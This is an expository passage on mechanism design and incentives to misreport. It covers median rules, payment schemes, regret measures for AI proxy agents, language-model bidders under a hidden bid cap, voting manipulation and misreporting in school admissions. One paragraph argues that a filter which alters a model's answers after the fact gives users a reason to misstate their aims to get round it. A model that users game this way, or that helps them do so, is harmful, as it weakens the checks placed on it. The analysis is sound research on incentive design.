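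Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 how general this is. Call preferences single-peaked if a person has one ideal point and likes outputs less the further they lie from it on either side. When everyone has such preferences, Novikov reports, a rule that treats n people alike and is efficient (no other output would suit someone better and nobody worse) is strategy-proof if and only if it has the form

f = median(t₁, …, tₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁),

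where the t's are the reported ideals and the α's are fixed numbers. For a client and a contractor there is only one α, and it decides who does well. If the wall can be at most 12 metres long, setting α = 12 always produces the longer of the two ideals and setting α = 0 the shorter. So a median rule keeps both parties honest, but it need not split the difference between them.

If both parties report strategically, averaging their reports gives the same result as a median rule. Novikov describes a planner who averages experts' estimates while each expert tries to move the average towards a preferred figure. The equilibrium is the median of the experts' true ideals and certain fixed numbers. For two parties and a scale from 0 to 12, the only fixed number is the midpoint, 6. If their ideals are 8 and 2, they report 12 and 0, and the average is 6, which is the median of 8, 2 and 6. A planner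 who applied the median rule directly would get the same result from honest reports.

The median rule depends on single-peaked preferences. A client may want a 6-metre wall or none at all, because a 4-metre wall would leave a gap the dog can get through. If she honestly reports 6, she gets 4 metres, her least favourite of the three lengths, so she does better to report 0 and get no wall.

Other restrictions on preferences may not help. In an economy where people trade goods, we can assume that everyone wants more of each good, which rules out many conceivable rankings. Yet Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that a strategy-proof and efficient rule for exchange between two people must be dictatorial, as Hammond (2018) recounts in *Allocation Mechanisms, Incentives, and Endemic Institutional Externalities*. Later researchers found that efficient strategy-proof rules for larger groups are nearly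 dictatorial. Hammond's main exception is an economy with infinitely many people, in which nobody's report can move prices.

### Lotteries and payments

Choosing at random is another way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The platform could toss a coin and give the winner their favourite plan. Neither party can gain by lying, because a party's report matters only if that party wins the toss. Gibbard showed in 1977 that this method, called random dictatorship, is the only strategy-proof lottery that treats the parties alike and never selects an output when all parties prefer the same alternative. His result assumes three or more outputs and unrestricted preferences.

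Choosing by coin toss secures honesty but can leave both parties with less than another feasible project would give them. When the loft, the extension and the studio are all feasible, the coin selects either the loft or the extension, so the client expects (10 + 6)/2 = 8 and the contractor (2 + 8)/2 = 5. Both would do better with the studio, which gives the client 9 and the contractor 7, but the platform never builds it because neither ranks it first.

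Payments work better when both parties can measure their values in money. If we leave the studio aside, the compromise contractor could charge the client for any profit it gives up by not building the extension. She would pay no surcharge for the extension, 8 − 2 = 6 for the loft, and 8 for walking away. In general she pays 8 − u(x), so her net gain is v(x) + u(x) − 8. The contractor picks the plan with the highest r(x) + u(x), so if she reports honestly, it picks the plan that maximises her net gain. She then gets the extension and a net gain of 6, while misreporting to get the loft would leave her with 10 − 6 = 4.

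Without the surcharge, she would have got the loft and the full 10 by misreporting. The payments make honesty safe by charging her for what she would otherwise gain from lying, and the contractor ends up with 8 whatever she reports.

This scheme requires the contractor's profits to be known. If the contractor's values are private too, a theorem of Green and Laffont (1977) implies that no rule can at once make honesty a dominant strategy for both parties, always choose the plan with the largest total value, leave neither party worse off than the status quo, and do without an outside subsidy.

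Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, shows how much a mediator must know about the parties' preferences to get round that theorem. The requirement concerns the maximal surplus S, the largest total gain over the status quo that any option offers. For two parties, it is enough to know a number r such that S lies between r/2 and r. If the parties' payments must also sum to exactly zero, with nothing left over for a third party, the mediator has to know S itself. Nakamura proves that in both cases the impossibility returns if the mediator has the same kind of information but less of it.

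The two-party case shows where the bounds come from. Suppose a mediator chooses the plan with the largest total reported value and pays each party the other's reported value minus r/2. Each party's final gain is then the total value minus r/2, so both want the mediator to find the plan with the largest total, and reporting honestly helps it do so. Each party ends up with S − r/2, which is nonnegative if S is at least r/2. The payments add up to S − r, so the mediator needs no subsidy if S is at most r.

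In the client's case, the extension has the largest total, 6 + 8 = 14. If the mediator knows only that S is between 10 and 20, then r = 20. The client pays 2 and the contractor pays 4, so each gains 4 and the mediator keeps the remaining 6. If the mediator knows that S is exactly 14, the contractor pays the client 1 and each gains 7. With n parties, S must lie between (n − 1)r/n and r, so the mediator needs more precise knowledge as the group grows.

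Nakamura assumes that everyone knows which options are available. If the loft were worth 13 to the client, S would be 15 when the beams are strong enough and 14 when they are not. A mediator who had not seen the beams could still set r = 20, because both figures lie between 10 and 20. But the mediator would not know the exact surplus, so could not promise that the payments would balance.

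## How much a misreport can gain

When the contractor refuses unprofitable plans only after reading the client's choice, the client gets 6 if she reports honestly and 9 if she ranks the studio first. The best feasible plan is the loft, worth 10 to her, but she cannot get it with any report. Honesty therefore gets her 4 less than the loft would, and she can recover 3 of that by misreporting.

Dube's work on automated proxies, published in July 2026, gives a general way to find how much a misreport can recover.

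### Two measures of regret

Dube's term for the principal's menu is the reachable set. It contains every action the agent would take under some report. These may be actions such as bids, whose results depend on chance and on other people. Let U(a) be the principal's expected payoff from action a, judged by her true preferences, and let h be the action the agent takes after an honest report. Two quantities measure how far h falls short:

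- ordinary regret, R, is the highest U(a) among all the actions open to the agent, minus U(h);
- within-range regret, W, is the highest U(a) among the reachable actions, minus U(h).

For the client above, R is 4 and W is 3.

Dube's main theorem is that the most a principal can gain by misreporting equals W. Each report leads the agent to take one reachable action, and each reachable action has a report that leads to it, so choosing the best report amounts to choosing the best reachable action. W is the payoff from that action minus U(h), the payoff from honesty. Since the reachable actions are only some of those open to the agent, W is never larger than R. Honesty is optimal exactly when W is zero, that is, when the agent already responds to an honest report with the best reachable action.

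The proof does little more than unpack the definitions, but the theorem is still useful. If the principal knows which actions she can obtain and what each is worth to her, she can tell whether honesty is safe without examining every possible lie.

W can be low even when the agent is bad. Suppose a bidding program always bids zero, and its client could have won an item worth 200 to her for 50. The program's reachable set contains only the zero bid, so the best reachable action is the one she already gets, and W is zero. Ordinary regret is 150, because it also counts bids that the program would never make.

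Dube compared the two measures in 60,000 randomly generated games, giving each agent a random reachable set. Within-range regret was below ordinary regret in 58% of the games and zero in 20%. It averaged 1.17, against 1.64 for ordinary regret, so misreporting could on average recover about 70% of what honest principals lost. These percentages depend on how Dube generated the games, and real agents may be more or less responsive to reports. But the games show that someone who used ordinary regret to judge the temptation to lie would often overestimate it.

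### An agent that bids the reported value

Suppose a client values an item at 200, and her software bids whatever value she reports. Her only rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300, so a bid of b wins with probability b/300.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. When the client wins with a bid of b, she pays b/2 on average, so her expected payoff is (b/300)(200 − b/2). This is highest at b = 200, where it equals 66.67. A higher bid would add only wins at prices above 200, and a lower bid would lose some wins at prices below 200. An honest report therefore gets her the best possible bid, and both regrets are zero.

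In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so a bid of b has an expected payoff of (200 − b)b/300. If she reports honestly, the software bids 200, which earns her nothing even if she wins. The best bid is 100, with an expected payoff of 33.33, and she can get it by reporting a value of 100. Both regrets are 33.33 because she can get the software to make any bid by choosing her report.

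If the software instead bids half the reported value, the client does best to report honestly in the first-price auction. But in the second-price auction, an honest report leads to a bid of 100 and earns 50, while claiming a value of 400 earns 16.67 more. Within-range regret therefore depends on the agent and the mechanism, and on how rivals behave, which these calculations hold fixed. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, find that when both bidders use learning software, honest reporting is optimal in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones.

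Designers of bidding agents sometimes assume honest reports. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, built language-model agents that ask people what they want and then bid for bundles of goods. Their best design reached nearly efficient allocations with as few as a fifth of the questions an older method needed. They assume truthful reporting partly because much of the research on such auctions does. In their auction, however, a winning bidder pays the value her agent reported for the bundle. If the agent has learned her value exactly, she pays her full value, like the honest client in the first-price auction, and she may gain by understating what the goods are worth to her. Some of their agents reduce the values they infer by a quarter to avoid overbidding, which would leave her some of the surplus.

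### Measuring the gain

Economists were measuring the gain from lying before Dube connected it to an agent's behaviour. A mechanism is γ-incentive compatible if nobody can gain more than γ by misreporting. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, show how to estimate γ without knowing the full distribution of participants' preferences. They take a sample of participants and a grid of possible true values and reports. For each pair on the grid, they average the gain from misreporting over the sample, then use the largest average as the estimate. Payoffs jump when one bid overtakes another, so a profitable misreport might fall between two grid points. Balcan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a fine enough grid misses little of the possible gain, and the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample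 size.

Dube uses this method because calculating the gain exactly can be impractical. Suppose the other parties' private information determines whether each variable in a logical formula is true or false. One particular lie earns 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, while an honest report always earns 0. If every combination of true and false values is equally likely, the expected gain from the lie is the share of combinations that make the formula true. Calculating it exactly therefore requires counting those combinations, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for every formula.

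An estimate can also go out of date when the agent's software changes. Suppose an update moves each of the agent's actions by at most Δ, and the principal's payoff changes by at most L for each unit of movement. The best reachable payoff and the honest payoff can then each shift by at most LΔ, so W changes by at most 2LΔ. Adding 2LΔ to the old estimate keeps it valid after a small update, but a large update calls for a new estimate.

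The size of the gain also depends on how one measures it. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* studies rules that combine several people's rankings into one.

The incentive ratio is the largest multiple of a person's honest payoff that she can reach by lying. This ratio is infinite for the client whose software bids her full value in a first-price auction, because she earns nothing by reporting honestly, even though lying gains her only 33.33.

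Both measures require numerical payoffs, which a ranking of candidates doesn't provide. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many extra copies of her honest vote a voter would need, in the worst case, to do at least as well as with her best lie. With four candidates and 1,001 voters, she would need 1,000 under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, and 2 under the Borda count, which awards points by rank. In general, the Borda count requires m − 2 extra copies for m candidates, however many people vote. The paper proves that no rule can guarantee a lower number for electorates of every size if it treats voters alike and gives every candidate some way to win.

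The same count works for the compromise contractor. It builds the extension for an honest client because the extension's total is 14 and the loft's is 12. If her husband shares her preferences and the contractor adds his honest report to hers, the loft wins 22 to 20. Her best lie therefore gains her as much as one extra honest report would.

### Constraints placed on an agent

The owner of an agent may limit what it does, for instance by capping its bids. Dube models such a constraint as a rule that replaces some of the agent's reachable actions with others. Suppose that, before the constraint, one reachable action a\* is better for the principal than all the rest. The constraint can have three properties:

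- it is binding if an honest report no longer gets her a\*;
- it is truthful if honesty is still optimal under the constraint;
- it is capability-preserving if some report still gets her a\*.

No constraint can be binding while honesty is optimal and some report still gets the principal a\*. If some report gets her a\*, then a\* is the best action on her menu, because the constraint adds no actions to the menu. If honesty is also optimal, an honest report must get her a\*, so the constraint is not binding.

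Dube also shows how much the principal must lose. Let κ, the capability loss, be the drop from U(a\*) to the best payoff she can still reach. Suppose the constraint moves the honest action at least a distance ε away from a\*, and every reachable action that far away is worth at least δ less to her. Then

κ + W ≥ δ.

κ is the drop from a\* to the best action the principal can still reach, and W is the drop from that action to the result of honest reporting. Together they equal the whole drop from a\* to the honest result, which is at least δ. Subtracting κ proves that W is at least δ − κ.

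The first-price auction shows how different constraints divide this loss. Suppose the client values the item at 200 and her software bids half of what she reports, so an honest report produces her ideal bid of 100. A bid that differs from the ideal by ε costs her ε²/300. A soft cap leaves bids up to 40 unchanged and reduces the part above 40 to two fifths, which turns a bid of 100 into 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64. Under a ban on bids above 64, the software chooses the best bid allowed, which is also 64. A hard cap lowers every bid above 40 to 40.

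| Constraint | Bid after an honest report | Capability loss, κ | Within-range regret, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft cap | 64 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Ban on bids above 64 | 64 | 4.32 | 0 |
| Hard cap at 40 | 40 | 12 | 0 |

An honest client does equally well under the soft cap and the ban. But under the soft cap, she can recover her loss by reporting a value of 380. The software then bids 190, and the cap reduces this to 100. Under the ban, no report gets her a bid above 64, so she has no reason to lie.

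The difference comes from when the constraint acts. If the software picks the best bid from a fixed set of allowed bids, the menu characterisation implies that the client can't gain by misreporting. The soft cap instead changes the bid after the software has chosen it, and the software doesn't choose again. Changing the bid afterwards doesn't always reward misreporting, though. The hard cap also does this, but it turns the bid from an honest report into the best bid still available. The client loses 12 as a result, but has no reason to misreport.

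For AI models, the theorem implies that people have a reason to misreport their aims when a filter alters the model's answers but the best answer can still be obtained. A model that chooses the best permitted answer does not give them this reason.

### Language models under a bid cap

Dube tested this reasoning on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Dube told each model to bid for a client in the first-price auction described above and to maximise the client's expected surplus. Dube applied the soft cap to the bids without telling the models. Each model received 25 reported values, from 50 to 650, and Dube used its bids to calculate within-range regret for clients with true values of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300.

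Average within-range regret was positive for every model, ranging from 2.2 to 5.8. Seventeen models bid half the reported value, up to a maximum of 300, and all had an average regret of 5.79. Their clients would have done best by inflating their reports by a factor of 1.76 on average. Regret rose with the client's true value, from 0.12 at 100 to 14.40 at 300. The ideal bids would have earned 37.5 on average, so misreporting could recover about 15% of that.

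A model could score lower without bidding better. If a model had bid the full 200 for a client with that value, the cap would have reduced the bid to 104, close to the ideal of 100. The two mistakes would have nearly cancelled out, leaving W at only about 0.05. Dube reports that the smaller models scored lower because they bid imprecisely.

Because a first-price auction might itself reward misreporting, Dube also ran a second-price version with one model from each provider. All five models bid the reported value, up to a cap of 300, so honesty would have been optimal without the cap. With the cap, W averaged 5.44 and the best reports were 1.54 times the true values. Honest clients lost 18.4 on average compared with uncapped bidding, so misreporting could recover less than a third of their loss. At a true value of 300 it could recover nothing, because an honest report already produced the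 highest bid the cap allowed.

Dube also asked the same five models to choose from a list of four bids: a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the reported value. Four models chose half, which brought W to zero. GPT-4o chose three quarters, and its W was 9.39, higher than its 5.77 under the cap. This is weaker evidence about the timing of constraints than it may seem, because the list always included the ideal bid for an honest client and so did not stop a good bidder from making it. The comparison does show that honesty is safe only if the agent can recognise the best option it is allowed.

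When the models were told the formula for the cap, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their bids almost perfectly, bringing W to 0.00 and 0.09. The other three overcorrected, and their W rose to between 9.0 and 14.1.

The figure of 5.79 provides little information about any particular model, because anyone can calculate it from the cap Dube designed and the rule of bidding half the reported value, without running a model. The experiment shows that many models do follow this rule, and that a constraint of this kind would then reward exaggeration. It cannot show whether the safety training or filters in deployed models work like the soft cap, or how much their users could gain. Dube leaves that measurement to future work. No human clients took part, so the experiment measured the reward for misreporting, not how often people would misreport.

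A model that bids well in Dube's auction may bid badly in others. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran uncapped first-price auctions among three copies of the same model. GPT-5 mini's bids differed from the equilibrium bid by an average of 0.08% of the typical equilibrium bid. GPT-4o's differed by 27.6%, mostly because it overbid, although it had bid almost perfectly in Dube's auction. An agent that overbids can give its client a reason to understate her value even if nobody has constrained the agent.

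### Knowing what a report will do

W is the gain from the best possible misreport, and a principal can count on it only if she can foresee what each report will do. Suppose the client with a value of 200 reports 380 because she believes the soft cap is in place. If she is right, she gains 4.32. If there is no cap, the software bids 190, and she ends up 27 worse off than if she had reported honestly. The report is worth making only if she is at least 86% sure of the cap. If she reports 220 instead, she gains about 0.91 with the cap and loses 0.33 without it, so that report is worth making if she is at least 27% sure.

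Voters face the same difficulty. Berker and colleagues note that under many voting rules a voter cannot be sure a lie is safe unless she knows a large share of the other votes. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) points out that a small gain may not be worth the effort of finding a successful lie.

A principal who knows the agent's rule may still foresee only a range of results. Advertisers who give targets to bidding software face this problem, because the programs' bids can settle into more than one equilibrium. Suppose an honest report would earn an advertiser between 5 and 8, and a misreport between 4 and 7. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, require the worst honest result to be at least as good as the best result of any misreport. Honesty fails this test, because 5 is less than 7. Liaw and Zhu (2025),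 in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, compare worst with worst and best with best, and honesty passes both tests. They prove that second-price auctions also pass both when advertisers set a target cost per sale and can misreport only by understating it, although such auctions fail the stricter first test.

Dube avoids this difficulty by holding the other agents' behaviour fixed. In real advertising markets, however, a changed report can set off a chain of responses, as Li and Tang (2022) describe in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*. The theorem also counts every reachable action, including those the principal has never thought of. A client who has never heard of loft conversions might be able to get one by submitting a certain report, but she has no way of knowing which.

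## Misreporting without knowing which outputs exist

A misreport that would otherwise help the client can hurt her if the contractor can build something she has never thought of. When the compromise contractor could offer only the loft conversion and the extension, the client could get the loft by understating what the extension was worth to her. That may not work if the contractor can build something else too.

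### A misreport that backfires

Suppose the contractor's form accepts values from 0 to 10. The loft is still worth 10 to the client and 2 to the contractor, and the extension is still worth 6 to the client and 8 to the contractor. The contractor can also build a conservatory, plan e, which is worth 3 to the client and 7 to the contractor. It is always feasible, but she doesn't know that. Her report covers it anyway, because she states her wishes in general terms (floor space, light, warmth in winter), and the contractor can work out from them that a conservatory is worth 3 to her.

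If she reports honestly, the extension scores 14, the loft 12 and the conservatory 10. The contractor builds the extension and she gets 6, whether or not the beams can bear a loft.

Believing that the extension is the loft's only rival, she might report it at 0, which cuts its score to 8. If the beams are strong, the contractor builds the loft and she gains 4. If they are weak, it builds the conservatory and she loses 3. With probability p that the loft is feasible, the misreport changes her expected payoff by

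4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3,

so it pays only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. The client herself would think it pays at any p above zero. As far as she knows, the extension only has to beat having no plan, and a score of 8 does that easily.

A more cautious client might report the extension at 3. This was safe when the extension was the loft's only rival, and it is still safe here because the extension scores 11 and the conservatory 10. But the contractor may also sell a luxury conservatory, also worth 3 to her but worth 8.5 to the contractor. It scores 11.5, more than the extension, so she gets it whenever the beams are weak.

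| Value she reports for the extension | Her payoff if the loft is feasible | If it is not | If it is not, and the luxury conservatory is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

No misreport, however cautious, is safe against every output the contractor might be able to produce. The loft can score at most 10 + 2 = 12, so to get it she must report the extension at less than 4, which leaves the extension below 12 as well. Suppose the contractor could also turn her front room into a showroom for its own products, which is worth 0 to her and 13 to the contractor. After an honest report, the extension beats the showroom by 14 to 13. After any report that puts the loft ahead of the extension, the showroom beats both, and she gets 0 instead of 6 even if the beams are strong.

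To misreport safely, then, she has to know something about F, though she doesn't need a complete list. It would be enough to know that no plan worth less than 6 to her would earn the contractor as much as 11. She could then report the extension at 3, every worse plan at 0 and every better plan honestly. The extension would score 11, more than any worse plan, so she would never get anything worse than the extension. If she would have got a better plan by reporting honestly, she still does at least as well, because she has lowered the scores of only the extension and worse plans.

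### When the scale has no top

The client can do without this knowledge if the form sets no upper limit. She can then multiply all her values by the same number λ, greater than 1. Let h be the output she gets by reporting honestly and s the output she gets by scaling up. The contractor chose each of them for its score, so

v(h) + u(h) ≥ v(s) + u(s), and

λv(s) + u(s) ≥ λv(h) + u(h).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling common terms gives (λ − 1)(v(s) − v(h)) ≥ 0, so s is worth at least as much to her as h, whatever F contains.

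If she doubles every value she reports, the loft scores 22, the extension 20, the luxury conservatory 14.5 and the showroom 13. She gets the loft when it is feasible and the extension when it is not. As the multiplier λ grows, the contractor's own profit counts for less and it becomes nearly loyal. If its profits on different plans differ by at most D, the plan she gets is worth at most D/λ less to her than the best feasible one. With profits between 0 and 13 and λ = 10, she loses at most 1.3.

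Scaling up is safe because it raises every better output relative to every worse one, including pairs she has never considered. By contrast, understating only the extension also lowered it relative to plans she liked less. With a limit of 10, however, she cannot scale up, because she already values the loft at 10.

### Misreports that can never hurt

Voters face a similar problem when they don't know how other people will vote. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) represents a voter's knowledge as an information set, which contains every combination of other people's votes that she considers possible. A dominating manipulation is an untruthful vote that is at least as good for her as a truthful vote under every combination in the set, and better under at least one.

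The client's information set consists of the feasible sets she considers possible. If she is right that only the loft is in doubt, reporting the extension at either 0 or 3 dominates honesty. If she also allows for the ordinary conservatory, only reporting the extension at 3 dominates honesty, and if she allows for the luxury version too, neither report does.

If she thinks the contractor might have an output with any value from 0 to 10 and any profit, no misreport dominates honesty. If she understates an output she would have got by reporting honestly, she risks getting a worthless one with a slightly lower honest score instead, because she cannot report its value as below 0. If she overstates an output enough to get it, she risks losing a perfect one, because she cannot report that one's value as above 10. Without these limits, doubling every value would dominate honesty even if she knew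 nothing about F.

Conitzer and colleagues find that ignorance protects many voting rules in the same way. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, only dictatorial rules are immune to dominating manipulations when a voter knows everyone else's votes. If she knows nothing about the other votes, the Borda count is immune, and so is every rule that elects the candidate who would beat each rival head to head, whenever one exists. Other rules that award points by rank are then immune if there are at least 6(m − 2) other voters for m candidates, or 18 for five candidates.

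Between these extremes, a voter who knows only who is currently ahead has no dominating manipulation under most rules, but a voter who knows the current scores often has one. If the scores show that her favourite is too far behind to win, she can safely switch to a less preferred candidate who still has a chance.

Partial information can also make a safe lie hard to find. Under the Borda count, deciding whether one exists is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently) even when each vote is missing at most four pairwise comparisons. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) likewise finds that, for many rules, a few missing comparisons make manipulation intractable.

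Conitzer and colleagues conclude that limiting what voters know is a promising way to prevent strategic voting. That holds for voters who refuse all risk, but others may still have a reason to lie under a rule that is immune to dominating manipulations. For example, a client who is 90% sure of the beams expects to gain 3.3 by reporting the extension at 0, so she may do it despite the chance of getting a conservatory.

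### Best cases and worst cases

A person who can't work out what would happen in each situation may still know a report's best and worst possible results. Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, call a profitable misreport obvious if its best case is better than the best case of honesty, or its worst case is better than the worst case of honesty. They prove that these are exactly the misreports someone could recognise as profitable without reasoning through the situations one at a time. *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022) describes such a person as knowing the range of results each report can have, but not which situation produces which result.

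That range differs from the menu, which holds F fixed and varies the report. *A Note on Obvious Manipulations of Quantile Stable Mechanisms* (2025) uses the term "option set" for what remains possible when the report is fixed and everything else varies.

Suppose the ordinary conservatory is in F and the loft is in doubt. If the client reports honestly, her option set contains only the extension. If she reports the extension at 0, it contains the loft and the conservatory instead. This manipulation is obvious, in the sense of easy to spot, because it raises her best case from 6 to 10. It still loses money on average when p is below 3/7.

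A misreport can also improve the worst case. Suppose the loft is ruled out, but the contractor may be able to build a sunroom worth 3 to her and 12 to the contractor. The sunroom scores 15 and beats the extension if she reports honestly, but scores 12 and loses if she reports its value as 0. The misreport raises her worst case from 3 to 6 and leaves her best case at 6. *Contractual Structure and Obvious Manipulation in Many-to-Many Matching* (2026) gives similar pairs of examples from matching markets, including one where a misreport raises a participant's worst outcome from no match to a match and leaves the best unchanged.

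*Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) proves that a voter with a best-case obvious manipulation also has a worst-case one under voting rules that award points by rank, provided there are at least three candidates and three voters.

Under this test, no misreport is obvious if the principal thinks any output is possible. Some output worth 10 to her might be so profitable that the contractor would build it whatever she reports, and so might some output worth nothing. Every report then has a best case of 10 and a worst case of 0. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about mechanisms for groups. Under a mild assumption about the preferences people may have, the test does not distinguish between reasonable mechanisms.

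*Worst-case Strategy-proofness* (2026) introduces a stricter standard for voting, which requires honesty to be the best choice in every situation where it leads to its worst possible outcome. The standard is meant for people who can guess what such a situation would look like. The compromise contractor fails it because an honest client gets the extension whether the beams are strong or weak. Strong beams are therefore one of her worst cases, and there a misreport would have got her the loft.

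### Candidates who may drop out

A hiring committee often ranks its candidates before it knows who would accept the job. In *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, Lu and Boutilier (2010) treat the committee's ranking as an instruction to offer the job to the highest-ranked candidate who turns out to be available. They ask how to combine the members' rankings to minimize the average number of members whose favourite available candidate is passed over.

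With one member, this instruction describes a loyal agent facing an unknown F, and honesty is best. With several members, a lie may help if everyone is available but hurt if someone drops out.

A committee of seven holds a plurality vote among the available candidates, using rankings its members submitted earlier. Lu and Boutilier show that this policy minimises the expected number of disappointed members if the committee is not restricted to a single collective ranking. Three members rank Cara first, then Ann, then Bea. Three rank Bea first, then Cara, then Ann. The seventh ranks Ann first, then Bea, then Cara. Ties go to Cara.

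If all three candidates are available and the seventh member ranks them honestly, Bea and Cara tie at three votes each and Cara gets the job. The seventh member could have got her second choice, Bea, by ranking Bea first. But if Cara has taken another job, her three supporters' votes count for Ann. Ann then wins by four votes to three if the seventh member ranks honestly, but Bea wins if the seventh member puts Bea first.

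Suppose the seventh member values Ann at 10, Bea at 6 and Cara at 0, and only Cara might drop out. Lying gets her 6 whether or not Cara drops out, while honesty gets her 10 if Cara drops out and 0 otherwise. She should lie if the chance of Cara dropping out is below 60%. Here the misreport goes wrong when an option is missing, whereas the client's went wrong because of an option she didn't know was there.

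### Applicants who do not know where they will get in

School and job matching show how people behave when they rank options without knowing which ones they can have. Applicants are less uncertain than the client, since they can look up every programme on offer and are unsure only which would admit them. Many misreport their preferences even under deferred acceptance with unlimited list length, where misreporting can't help them for the same reason it can't help a principal with a loyal agent.

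Researchers rarely know what applicants truly prefer, but nearly everyone should prefer a place with a scholarship to the same place without one. *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, uses this comparison to study admissions to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology, which adopted a version of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two separately. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no obligations. Nobody at the programmes saw the lists, and every email from the matching system advised applicants to submit their true preferences.

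In 2014 and 2015, 704 lists included the unfunded version of a place that was also available with a scholarship. Of these, 137 (19.5%) ranked the funded version lower or left it out. If nearly everyone prefers having the money, this is a minimum for misreporting in this group, because the count excludes applicants who misreported only their preferences between different programmes.

In the United States, Alex Rees-Jones surveyed medical students after they applied for hospital residencies. Hassidim and colleagues report that 17% of the 579 who responded said their list did not represent their true order of preference. Only 5% gave strategic reasons. The others cited reasons such as family or location, or said they had made a mistake. Some of them may have been honest in the economist's sense, since a person's preferences can include wanting to live near her family. But surveys can miss misreporting.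 When Hassidim and colleagues interviewed 53 Israeli applicants who had ranked a scholarship lower or left it out, only 29 acknowledged doing so.

Hungary's college admissions system is much larger, with about 100,000 applicants a year. Applicants who list the fee-paying version of a programme can add the tuition-free version at no extra charge. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) finds that 11% of applicants passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices changed the result, at an average cost of $6,600.

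Australian applicants make similar choices. *Strategic ‘Mistakes’* (Artemov, Che and He, 2017) reports that a non-negligible share use a clearly dominated strategy, but that most of these mistakes don't affect what the applicant gets.

*Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) reviews several surveys from other countries which suggest that people commonly leave out what they think they can't have. In Mexico City, 20% of students who named a selective school as their favourite did not list it first, and fewer than 3% of those students had used all 20 lines on the form. In Chile, 90% of college applicants listed fewer programmes than the form allowed, yet only 43% said they had ranked their true favourite first. In Denmark, 20% of surveyed applicants said they would have submitted a different list if they could have got in anywhere. Few of these people were short of space,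 so length limits cannot explain most of the omissions.

### Are these mistakes costly?

An applicant who leaves out a programme that would have rejected her gets the same place as if she had listed it. Her misreport is then as harmless as the client's careless ranking of the plans that are worse than the extension.

Most of the scholarship omissions seem to have been harmless in this way. Hassidim and colleagues estimated the losses in Israel by correcting the lists of 130 applicants who had misreported and running the match again. When they moved each scholarship to just above the unfunded version of the same place, 3 applicants gained a scholarship. When they moved it to the top of the list, 10 did. So between 2% and 8% had lost a scholarship, worth at least about $2,050 a year.

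However, the small number of scholarships limited how many people could lose one. Of the 567 applicants who had not misreported in this way, 60 (11%) received a funded place. If the 130 who did had been equally strong candidates and had ignored their chances when misreporting, one would expect about 14 of them to have lost funding. The estimate of 3 to 10 is lower, but not low enough to suggest that applicants could reliably tell when a scholarship was out of reach. The 130 were also weaker candidates on average, which would itself lower the number.

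Hungary provides better evidence that people respond to their chances. In 2012 the government sharply cut the number of tuition waivers in business and economics, law and the social sciences. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018) report in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* that mistakes in applications to those fields then more than quadrupled. They also compared programmes on the same applicant's list and found more mistakes where waivers were harder to get. Their later paper, *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024), confirms the effect of selectivity.

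A laboratory experiment by Shengwu Li provides similar evidence. In groups of four, each person saw their own randomly drawn priority score and ranked money prizes, which the computer then assigned in order of score. When Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people with the lowest score were about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport than people with the highest. Ability can't explain that gap, because the scores were random. Each misreport cost an average of 21 cents, in a game where people earned about 64 cents a round.

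Applicants seem to misreport more when they expect it not to matter, and they are often wrong. A Hungarian applicant who leaves out a waiver gains nothing if she is right that she had no chance of getting it, and loses thousands of dollars if she is wrong. The average loss is roughly $800 to $1,200 across everyone who made this choice, including those for whom it changed nothing. Most of these mistakes turned out not to matter, but that doesn't mean they were reasonable choices at the time.

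Leaving out a long shot could be reasonable if hoping for it would lead to disappointment. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) models students who deliberately submit incorrect preferences for this reason. The proof that honesty is best assumes that a student cares only about the place she ends up with, but in this model she also cares about avoiding disappointment. According to the paper, ordinary confusion matters too.

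Confusion seems to explain part of the misreporting. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues tested different ways of explaining the mechanism in an experiment. The explanations changed behaviour little on average, but participants whose understanding of why honesty is safe exceeded a certain level reported honestly at very high rates.

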